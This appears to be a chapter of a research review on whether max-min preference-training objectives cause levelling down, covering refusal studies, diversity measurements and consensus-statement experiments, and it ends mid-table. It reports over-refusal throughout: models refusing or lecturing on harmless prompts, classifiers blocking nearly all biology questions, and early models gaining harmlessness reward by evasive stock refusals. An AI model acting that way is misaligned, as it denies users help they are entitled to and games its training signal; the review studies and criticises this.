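A model that declines a harmless request gives the user nothing and rarely helps anyone else, so over-refusal seems to be a case of levelling down. But it supports the worry about max-min training only if such training causes it, and no published study appears to link over-refusal to a max-min objective over groups of people. The best-documented cases come from training that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

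### Objectives and groups of people

Developers usually judge a reply to a sensitive request on helpfulness, which is how well it does what the user needs, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids hurting the user or anyone else. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines a helpful assistant as one that acts in people's best interests, and a harmless assistant as one that avoids harming those same people. A reply that scores high on harmlessness but low on helpfulness may therefore serve the same people well in one way and badly in another.

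A developer could apply a max-min rule to objectives by scoring each reply on whichever objective it meets less well. The mathematics would be the same as for groups, but an objective has no wellbeing, so it cannot be worse off. To find out who loses from a low helpfulness score, the developer has to ask whom the reply affects.

Such a rule would not generally favour refusals either, because a bare refusal scores badly on helpfulness. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives reward scores for two replies to a request for help with a phishing website.

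| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, and offers guidance on a legitimate version | 11.81 | 12.31 | 11.81 |
| Declines, and warns that phishing is a serious crime | −5.06 | 18.50 | −5.06 |

Maximising the lower score selects the first reply, while maximising harmlessness alone selects the second. The comparison is rough because the two scales may not match, but it suggests that models become evasive when harmlessness specifically is protected, however low helpfulness falls.

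### Harmlessness training that rewarded evasion

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to a model and compared two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

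Many early models trained on these comparisons gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that". Helpfulness is harder to learn. During training, the harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while the helpfulness score stayed well within the usual range.

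The comparisons also taught the model little beyond refusing. Because workers picked the worse reply, the model could learn what to avoid but not how to respond thoughtfully to a harmful request. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that their crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. For new tests comparing models, the researchers told workers to prefer the more nuanced and transparent of two equally harmless replies. This resembles the tie-break in leximin, because harmlessness still comes first but an informative reply now beats an equally harmless evasive one. Under the new instruction, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old comparisons fell late in training,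 and the researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive.

The instruction changed only how workers rated finished models. To change the training itself, the researchers replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of an AI that followed written principles. They describe the resulting model as "virtually never evasive". But if they trained it too long, it added stock reassurances to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

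### The Llama 2 reward rule

Meta wrote a priority for safety into the reward itself. *Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models trained with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, whose scores run from 0 to 1. The developers tagged prompts that might draw an unsafe reply and combined the scores as follows:

- If the prompt has a tag, or the reply's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
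- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" uses a safety score of 0.15 as the threshold for filtering unsafe replies. On its safety test set, 89% of the replies below that threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe replies. The paper then rescales the reward and subtracts the usual KL penalty.

On a tagged prompt, the rule ignores helpfulness. A refusal with a safety score of 0.95 gets a higher reward than a useful reply with 0.94, and two equally safe replies get the same reward even if one is much more useful. On other prompts, the rule ignores safety once the safety score is above the threshold. One reply explaining how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.21 with a tag and 0.98 without one, whereas a max-min rule over the two objectives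 would give 0.21 in both cases.

Meta did not report how this rule affected refusals, but it did test the effect of adding safety data. The developers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores improved markedly, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals nevertheless became more common:

| Test prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
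|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| 210 harmless prompts that look dangerous | 15% | 27% |

Refusals on the ordinary prompts rose from one to eight, too few to move average helpfulness, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the change.

In one example from *Llama 2*, a user asked about the taste of "sex in a pan", which is a dessert. The model trained without safety data gave a confused answer that scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data lectured the user, and its answer scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. The reward rule would favour the lecture if the prompt were tagged as potentially unsafe.

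In the second example, a user asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and then invited her out for a slice. When trained on a quarter of the safety data, the model played along and scored 0.74 for safety and 0.91 for helpfulness. When trained on all of it, the model declined and objected to the word "abomination", scoring 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The refusal scored lower on both objectives, so neither Meta's rule nor a max-min rule over objectives would rank it higher. More likely, the model refused because it had learned to treat certain words as signs of danger.

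### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) directly tests sensitivity to words that make safe questions look unsafe. It has 250 safe questions, with 25 in each of ten categories. One category uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and another puts violent words in a safe context, such as a video game. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so the test also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones. For instance, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

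Two people classified every response. A full refusal declines to answer, even if it suggests an alternative, while a partial refusal mixes declining with answering. The table gives results for the safe questions. A system prompt is standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
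| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with safe contexts. Mistral-7B without a system prompt answered nearly every safe question but also complied with very unsafe requests.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of such prompts:

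1. A model with few safety restrictions writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrites each request as five harmless ones that other models might still refuse.
3. Three other models vote on whether each new prompt is safe, and the researchers keep those that win a majority.

The researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts that pass are still harmful. The full set has 80,000 prompts. A harder set contains about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so refusal rates on it are much higher than in everyday use. The researchers detected refusals by searching responses to the full set for stock phrases and by asking GPT-4 to check responses to the harder set.

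"OR-Bench" ranked 32 models by how often they refused harmful prompts and by how often they refused harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Safer models therefore tended to over-refuse more. But newer models generally over-refused less than their predecessors, so developers were already finding ways to ease the trade-off.

By 2026, the older over-refusal tests were close to saturated for leading text models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts from existing benchmarks, and the models answered almost everything in the classic sets. Searching for stock phrases is also likely to miss more refusals than it once did. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give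 reasons.

Researchers now often use another model to judge responses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. The second level includes hedging and leaving out key details, which a simple count of refusals would not include.

Over-refusal remains common in newer settings, such as models that take audio input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests these models on harmless queries that seem harmful, and reports average refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. Every model refused less often when the researchers added a written description of the background, which suggests that some refusals came from misjudging the context.

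Laboratories report much lower refusal rates on ordinary harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In July, it put Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest rates. But it also found that Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, refused more harmless ones too.

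These rates leave out any requests that separate classifiers block before the model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so users would still have received an answer in those cases. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but said its classifiers would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

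### From refusal to safe completion

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewards its models for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company's earlier models learned to either answer a request or refuse it, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed specifications when a user asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a user asked for the same information more bluntly.

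The new method, safe completion, evaluates the reply rather than the request. Each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a general explanation without dangerous details scores 0.6 and 0.95. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.57, so training favours the explanation. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

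Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automated grader found the safe-completion version safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on others. Among replies judged safe, those from the safe-completion version scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless and dual-use requests, and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

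Human reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The first two rows are stronger evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. The one small loss in the automated grading was that the safe-completion version broke the rules slightly more often on malicious requests for help with illicit activities. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less harmful.

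Refusal training was thus close to dominated on the two objectives, since another method made the model much more helpful with little or no loss of safety. But this is weaker evidence about over-refusal than it appears, because the largest gain came from better replies to malicious requests, and the improvement on clearly harmless ones was small. Yuan and colleagues also did not break the results down by user group.

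### Who gains and who loses from a refusal

If a model refuses to say where to buy a can of Coke, the user loses and nobody gains, so answering weakly dominates refusing. If every group includes users who get such refusals, the refusals lower every group's average score, and answering strictly dominates.

The losses may be far from equal, however. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology questions is much worse for biologists than for people who want recipes. A max-min objective that counted biologists as a group would give a developer a reason to reduce these refusals.

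Requests are harder to judge when their purpose is uncertain. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. Suppose 1,000 people send this message and ten of them are thieves. If the model refuses them all, 990 honest users go without an answer, and shops gain whatever protection comes from keeping the information from the thieves. Each of those 990 refusals is an over-refusal, but the policy as a whole trades the interests of users against those of potential victims. That trade-off is probably bad for shoplifting, since the methods are widely known, but it could be good for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon.

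Refusing is again dominated if a third reply serves honest users better without giving dishonest ones any more help. Advice on spotting shoplifters might be such a reply. The results of safe completion suggest that these replies are often available, so comparing a refusal only with a full answer can make refusing look more defensible than it is.

The potential victims in these cases might not form a preference group, since training counts only people whose preferences the developer has collected. But some raters may dislike a model that answers sensitive questions, even those asked by other people. Suppose two groups score the replies to a harmless question that sounds alarming as follows.

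| Reply | Cautious group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3 | 9 |
| Refusal | 5 | 4 |

Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy answers one time in seven and refuses otherwise, which gives each group an average score of 4.7. A policy that maximised the average of the two groups' scores would always answer, so a max-min objective can cause over-refusal. By the cautious group's own scores, this is a trade-off, because that group gains 1.7 points compared with always answering, while the other group loses 4.3.

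The max-min policy levels down if the cautious raters misjudged the risk. Suppose they scored the answer at 3 only because they thought it was dangerous, and would have given it 6 if they had known it was harmless. Always answering would then give the cautious group a true score of 6 and the other group 9, while the max-min policy gives them about 5.1 and 4.7. Both groups are worse off because one group's score was wrong. This differs from the earlier hypothesis that refusals score safely under every reward model, since here only one group needs to prefer the refusal.

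### Causes that do not involve groups

A max-min objective is not needed to explain the refusals developers have observed. Röttger and colleagues attribute many of them to lexical overfitting, in which a model relies too heavily on superficial word cues. System prompts also affected refusals in their tests. Adding a safety system prompt raised Mistral-7B's full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%, and removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals from 38% to 14%. Neither model was retrained, so a different training objective cannot explain these changes.

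The balance of the training data also affects how often models refuse or evade. False refusals rose as Meta added safety examples, and Anthropic's early models became less evasive when Bai and colleagues used more helpfulness prompts. The weight on each objective can have a similar effect. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a sexually explicit request. A version with equal weights also refused, but offered to write a milder romantic scene.

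Developers also often penalise a harmful answer more heavily than a needless refusal. Meta told the people who wrote its example replies to put harmlessness before helpfulness, and it left out comparisons in which a rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. Anthropic similarly chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1. These choices come closest to max-min because they guard against the worst outcome. But that outcome is a harmful reply rather than a badly served group, and a developer who cared only about the average could make the same choices if a single harmful reply did enough damage.

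Reward models can add errors of their own. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that models trained only on harmlessness did best overall but fell short on tasks where an answer should score higher than a refusal. Training one reward model on both objectives did not reliably solve this, apparently because the objectives interfered with each other.

The studies closest to a test of max-min training also combine objectives rather than the preferences of different groups. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), for example, compares ways of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness and measures how often each model refuses harmless questions. A direct test would repeat Srewa and colleagues' comparison of minimum and average aggregation, but using models that write free-form replies. It would measure how often each model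 refused harmless requests and how every group rated the replies.

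## Bland answers and loss of diversity

Bland answers are harder to recognise than refusals because they attempt the task, so researchers have to detect blandness indirectly. They also need a baseline, because ordinary preference training narrows what models write even when the objective doesn't protect the worst-off group.

### Measuring blandness

Researchers usually measure diversity by asking a model the same question many times and comparing its answers. They count the different words and phrases, or convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the embeddings are. Low variety does not make the answers bland. A model that always gave the same reply affirming the bereaved user's faith would have no variety, yet religious users would rate that reply highly. A model that rotated through twenty noncommittal condolences would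 score higher on variety, even though its answers were bland.

Variety can also come from bad answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore proposes measuring diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Suppose one model gives ten different answers, two of them usable, and another gives six, all usable. The second model gives the user more usable answers to choose from, even though the first is more varied.

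Another approach compares answers from different models. If the answers are all alike, a user who dislikes one model's answer gains little by switching to another. But the models may have converged on a good answer, and any two answers to the same question will share some vocabulary.

Specificity, or how much an answer commits to, is closer to what people usually mean by blandness. A researcher could test it by asking readers to match answers to prompts, since a bland answer would fit many prompts. But specific answers are not always better. In the earlier table of replies about loss, policy C differs from policy B only by an extra aside, which irritates secular users without benefiting religious ones.

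Ratings by the groups concerned are the most direct measure of how well an answer serves them. But a low rating does not show levelling down unless some alternative dominates the answer. The wording of the rating question also matters, because someone can agree completely with a platitude and still find it useless.

### Ordinary preference training narrows output

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning with full RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in wording, meaning and logic. They judged logical variety by how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other.

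After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had settled into a particular style. The measure of logical diversity showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on general instructions also showed none, possibly because the measures suit short texts better than long ones.

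The loss of variety did not make the summaries worse on average. Judged by GPT-4, the RLHF model's summaries beat the reference summaries more often than the fine-tuned model's did. RLHF may therefore help a user who wants one good summary but hurt one who wants several different ones.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, explain how training can distort people's preferences even when the reward model is perfect. For two answers, the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty reduces to:

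trained odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are the share who prefer the first answer divided by the share who prefer the second. The table applies the rule to invented cases.

| Starting probability of the answer | Raters who prefer it | β | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 51% |
| 50% | 51% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 50% | 51% | 0.01 | 98% |
| 1% | 70% | 1 | 2% |
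| 1% | 70% | 0.1 | 98% |

Training with a weak penalty turns a bare majority into near-unanimity. With a stronger penalty, the trained model can keep the starting model's imbalance and almost never give an answer that most raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences.

They found such imbalances in practice. When they drew two answers to each prompt, the starting model often assigned one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may be one reason, since longer answers are generally less probable.

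Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the best policy exactly reproduces the reward model's preference split. When they applied this term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, it reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, where 0 is a perfect match. Without that restriction, OPT-1.3B's output was extremely varied but useless. Its perplexity rose from about 7 to more than 2,300, roughly equivalent to picking each word fragment at random from thousands of options.

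When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became even less varied and performance fell. A large enough penalty should preserve variety by keeping the policy close to its starting point, so training probably did not reach the policy that is optimal under the formula.

Raters may also prefer typical text simply because it is familiar. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the starting model gives the more familiar one 90% of the time, and familiarity adds 0.1 times the logarithm of a reply's starting probability to its reward. With β = 0.1, the trained probabilities are proportional to the squares of the starting ones, so the familiar reply appears about 99% of the time. If every group shares this taste, it will affect all their reward models, and training will favour familiar text whether a developer averages the groups' scores or takes the minimum.

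### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowing across more than 70 models. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to the models and drew 50 answers per question from each, with settings that encourage variety. They measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings, on a scale where identical answers would score 1.

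For the 25 models reported in detail, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues give only a rough reference point. Randomly paired answers from their whole collection have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but two essays about different subjects would score low even if both were dull.

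In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. Even so, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same prompt. Some remains unexplained, because Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody has yet compared the models with a matching set of human answers.

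The two groups of researchers also disagree about the best-known example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and labelled the comparisons in each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images, such as a glacier, also appeared. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

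The repetition is still striking, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. A conventional default answer may therefore do little harm to users who know to ask for something unusual, but users who don't know this, or are too upset to experiment with prompts, depend on the default.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a set. Reward models and AI judges matched these ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but people disagreed about which they preferred. A developer who relies on such a reward model may miss what makes an unusual answer valuable to some users.

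### Comparing a max-min model with an average-reward model

The narrowing that Kirk and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues describe comes from training on a single reward, with no max-min term. So if a max-min model repeats itself or sounds like every other chatbot, its developer has no reason yet to blame the max-min rule. As in the test for levelling down, the developer should compare the model with one that differs only in averaging the groups' rewards. If 60% of the max-min model's replies are generic, compared with 55% of the average-reward model's, the choice of rule explains at most a small part of the problem.

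The rule could even have the opposite effect. An average dominated by a large majority can collapse onto that majority's favourite answer. In the a/b/c example, maximising the per-policy minimum gives a policy that alternates between two distinctive answers, while maximising the per-response minimum gives only the bland one. Measuring variety would distinguish these two policies, but the groups' ratings would be needed to distinguish the bland policy from one that always gives the majority's favourite, since neither varies.

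### Consensus statements chosen by different welfare rules

The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on statements written for people who disagree. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in Britain and put them in small groups to discuss questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The procedure had five steps:

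1. Each participant wrote a short opinion.
2. A 70-billion-parameter language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each candidate.
4. A welfare rule combined the predictions into one score per candidate, and the highest-scoring candidate won.
5. Participants rated the winner from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

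The main version's welfare rule was the average of participants' predicted scores. In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared it with the product of those scores and with the minimum, which selects the statement whose lowest predicted score is highest. They found no reliable difference between the rules in either the average or the lowest agreement rating.

In one of the nine comparisons, statements chosen by the average had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of the intended effect, and the confidence interval excluded chance. If the nine comparisons were independent and the rules equally good, the probability that at least one interval would exclude chance would still be about one in three. This result is therefore weak evidence that choosing by the minimum backfired.

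Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules gave similar results because choosing by the average already helped the strongest dissenters. There may have been little conflict to resolve, since groups were undivided on about half the questions in the main evaluation. The minimum also depends on one person's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can change the winner, whereas an average partly smooths out such errors. All three rules chose among candidates from the same model, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a developer trained the model itself to maximise the minimum.

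Participants did not rate vagueness. The instructions described a high-quality statement as clear, coherent and able to justify its position, so participants should have marked down a vague statement, but they might not have marked down a well-written platitude. Leaving some participants' opinions out when generating a statement provided a better check. Those participants agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about the same. If the statements had been platitudes that anyone would accept, leaving someone's opinion out should have made little difference.

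One example shows why a compromise is not always the safest choice. Four participants discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. The statement the model chose opposed a ban, on the ground that the home is private. Without the ranking step, the model proposed a ban only where children are present. The table gives each participant's agreement on the seven-point scale.

| Participant's own opinion | No ban in the home | Ban if children are present |
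|---|---|---|
| Against a ban, as impossible to police | 5 | 4 |
| Against a ban, as none of the government's business | 7 | 6 |
| For a complete ban | 3 | 2 |
| Against a ban, except around children | 7 | 4 |

All four participants, including the one who wanted smoking banned everywhere, preferred the statement that took a side to the partial ban. The partial ban is therefore strictly dominated, even though it looks like the middle position. This is only one example, and neither statement came from a worst-off rule.

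### Voting and word-by-word search

Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed this approach further in the Habermas Machine, published in 2024. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* describes it as a system in which a language model writes complete statements, participants criticise them, and a voting procedure chooses among them. This vote is neither a max-min rule nor an average of scores, so the system's success or failure would not show which of those rules works better.

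The Habermas Machine's example statements in that paper are not especially vague. It answered yes to whether Britain's ties to Europe should be stronger, then repeated one participant's opinion almost word for word. Its statement on eating animals also closely copies a single participant. Bakker and colleagues' system did something similar with a question about subsidising house prices, to which one of the five participants had answered no. The danger in these cases is more that the model presents one person's view as the group's than that it waters down everyone's views.

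Blair and Larson (2025) apply the worst-off rule while the statement is being written. They represent each participant by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that is given that person's opinion, and measure how well each copy predicts the words of the statement. The participant whose copy predicts them least well counts as the least satisfied. They then search for the sequence of words that does best for that participant.

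They note that a search that looks only one step ahead may produce hedging. If no single next word suits everyone, the safest choice is a noncommittal one, even when a longer phrase would express a view that everyone could accept with suitable qualifications. This resembles the problem with the per-response minimum, on a smaller scale. To reduce this problem, their lookahead method considers several words at a time. Their beam search method keeps several partial statements and extends the best ones.

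The table gives the perplexity of the statements for the least satisfied simulated participant, averaged over three questions. Lower is better.

| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, using Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

No participants rated these statements, and the comparison favours the search methods because they optimise the same kind of score that the table reports. In a further experiment with a different model, Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant. Lookahead did worst on average for the worst-off participant, behind the Habermas Machine procedure, which it had easily beaten on perplexity.

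Predictability is also a doubtful substitute for agreement. Blair and Larson tested it against the ratings of 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and found a positive but fairly low correlation. In another example, two of five participants answered yes when asked whether this is a golden age of democracy. Beam search had the lowest perplexity of any method on that question, but its sample statement begins by denying that this is a golden age.

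A score based on predictability may encourage blandness too, because stock phrases are easy to predict whatever a person believes. The lookahead statement on Europe recommends stronger ties, then adds three sentences of encouragement, including "Let's put the past behind us". All five participants had favoured close or friendly relations with Europe, so no disagreement required this padding. Blair and Larson did not generate matching statements by maximising the average, so their results do not show whether the worst-off rule caused the padding.

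### When a mild statement is a success

Unlike a private answer, a joint statement goes to everyone in the group, and they may all have to stand behind it. The group may therefore want to leave out claims that some members reject. A statement that five people somewhat agree with can then be more useful than one that four love and the fifth refuses to sign.

By this standard, Bakker and colleagues' system had some success. In 40.8% of rounds on questions that divided a group, it produced a statement that every participant at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 31.9% for the same model without the ranking step. On speed limits, its statement accepted the present limits but called for stricter enforcement near schools and other busy pedestrian areas. A council could act on this moderate position, whereas a statement that road safety matters to everyone might have won even more agreement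 but would not have helped anyone decide what to do.

This defence justifies mild answers only where people need a common text. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) treat a single consensus statement as one of several ways to serve people who disagree. A system could also show a range of views, choose a style that suits the user, or vary its answers across requests.

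## Other ways to give the worst-off group priority

Developers can help the group that a model serves worst without using a max-min objective. They can choose a less extreme rule, guarantee every group a minimum level, collect better data about poorly served people, or give different users different answers. Each option corrects only some causes of levelling down, so the right choice depends on the cause.

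### Less extreme rules

In the a/b/c example, the per-response minimum picks the bland answer c, even though both groups would do better with an even mixture of a and b. One less extreme rule that might seem to fix this is the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' scores, so doubling one group's score counts as much as doubling another's. The table compares it with leximin and the prioritarian sum of square roots.

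| Rule | a or b alone | c | Even mixture, using each group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0, then 10 | 4, then 4 | 5, then 5 |
| Nash product | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 |

All three rules select c if a developer applies them to one answer at a time. If the developer averages each group's scores first, they select the even mixture, as the max-min rule does. Changing the rule therefore makes no difference here, because the problem comes from applying the rule before averaging. A rule that gives extra weight to low scores within each answer counts group B's 0 for answer a heavily, without accounting for how answer b would make up for it.

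The order is easy to overlook. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or egalitarian objectives into reward modelling. A reward model normally scores one reply at a time, so a developer who followed this proposal literally could bring back the problem with the per-response minimum.

The Nash product also needs a meaningful zero. *GTAlign* (2025) uses a similar rule to balance the welfare of a user and a model, rather than of two groups. Its reward is the square root of the product of their welfare scores, partly because this is 0 whenever either score is 0. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. If a developer added 10 to every score in the a/b/c example, the product would be 200 for a and 196 for c, so the per-response choice would switch to a or b. Negative scores cause a worse problem, because two groups at −4 have the same product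 as two groups at 4.

### Giving the average some weight

The measurement example has a different fault. An error of 0.3 in group 1's score makes a max-min rule choose the bland answer, with measured scores of (1.0, 2), over the rich one, with (0.9, 9). Leximin changes nothing, because the lowest scores are not tied. A small weight on the average does help:

value = (1 − w) · lowest score + w · average score

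With w = 3%, the bland answer has a value of 1.015 and the rich answer 1.022, so the developer chooses the rich one. The choice switches at a w of about 2.8%. At 3%, the developer accepts a loss of one point in the lowest score only if the average rises by at least 32 points. The lowest score therefore still has very high priority, but no longer absolute priority.

Ramesh and colleagues propose the same compromise for losses:

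loss = (1 − χ) · weighted average of group losses + χ · highest group loss

Setting χ to 1 gives the worst-group objective, and setting it to 0 gives the weighted average. During training, the group with the highest loss gets extra weight, but no group's weight falls to zero. With two equally weighted groups and χ = 0.97, each group keeps at least 1.5% of the total weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future research.

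Any positive weight on the average also breaks ties, so (10, 5) now beats (5, 5). A weight of only about 0.2% is enough for (100, 5) to beat (5.1, 5.1). The per-response fault is much harder to correct this way. Answer a has a lowest score of 0 and an average of 5, while c scores 4 on both, so a developer who judged one answer at a time would need to give the average more than 80% of the weight to avoid c, which would leave little priority for the worst-off.

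The mixed objective also does not correct the measurement error. It selects the rich answer only because group 2 has so much to gain. If group 2 scored the rich answer at 2.05 instead of 9, the developer would choose the bland answer again, although both groups would truly be better off with the rich one. The Nash product and the sum of square roots also select the rich answer when group 2 scores it at 9 and the bland one when the score is 2.05. One advantage of the Nash product over the others is that multiplying all of one group's scores by a constant never changes how it ranks the answers.

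### A range of rules from minimum to maximum

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* offers a whole family of rules with one adjustable number, α. Srewa and colleagues give the formula for N groups with scores r₁ to r_N:

value = (1/α) · log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N]

When α is 0, the value is the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, low scores dominate the sum and the value approaches the lowest score, while as α becomes more positive, it approaches the highest. Raising any group's score raises the value, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking. When α is negative, moving a point from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, also raises the value.

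The family's developers tried five settings on a text summarisation task with three rewards. The table shows the same settings applied to the two examples, with each answer judged separately.

| α | a or b | c | Bland answer | Rich answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
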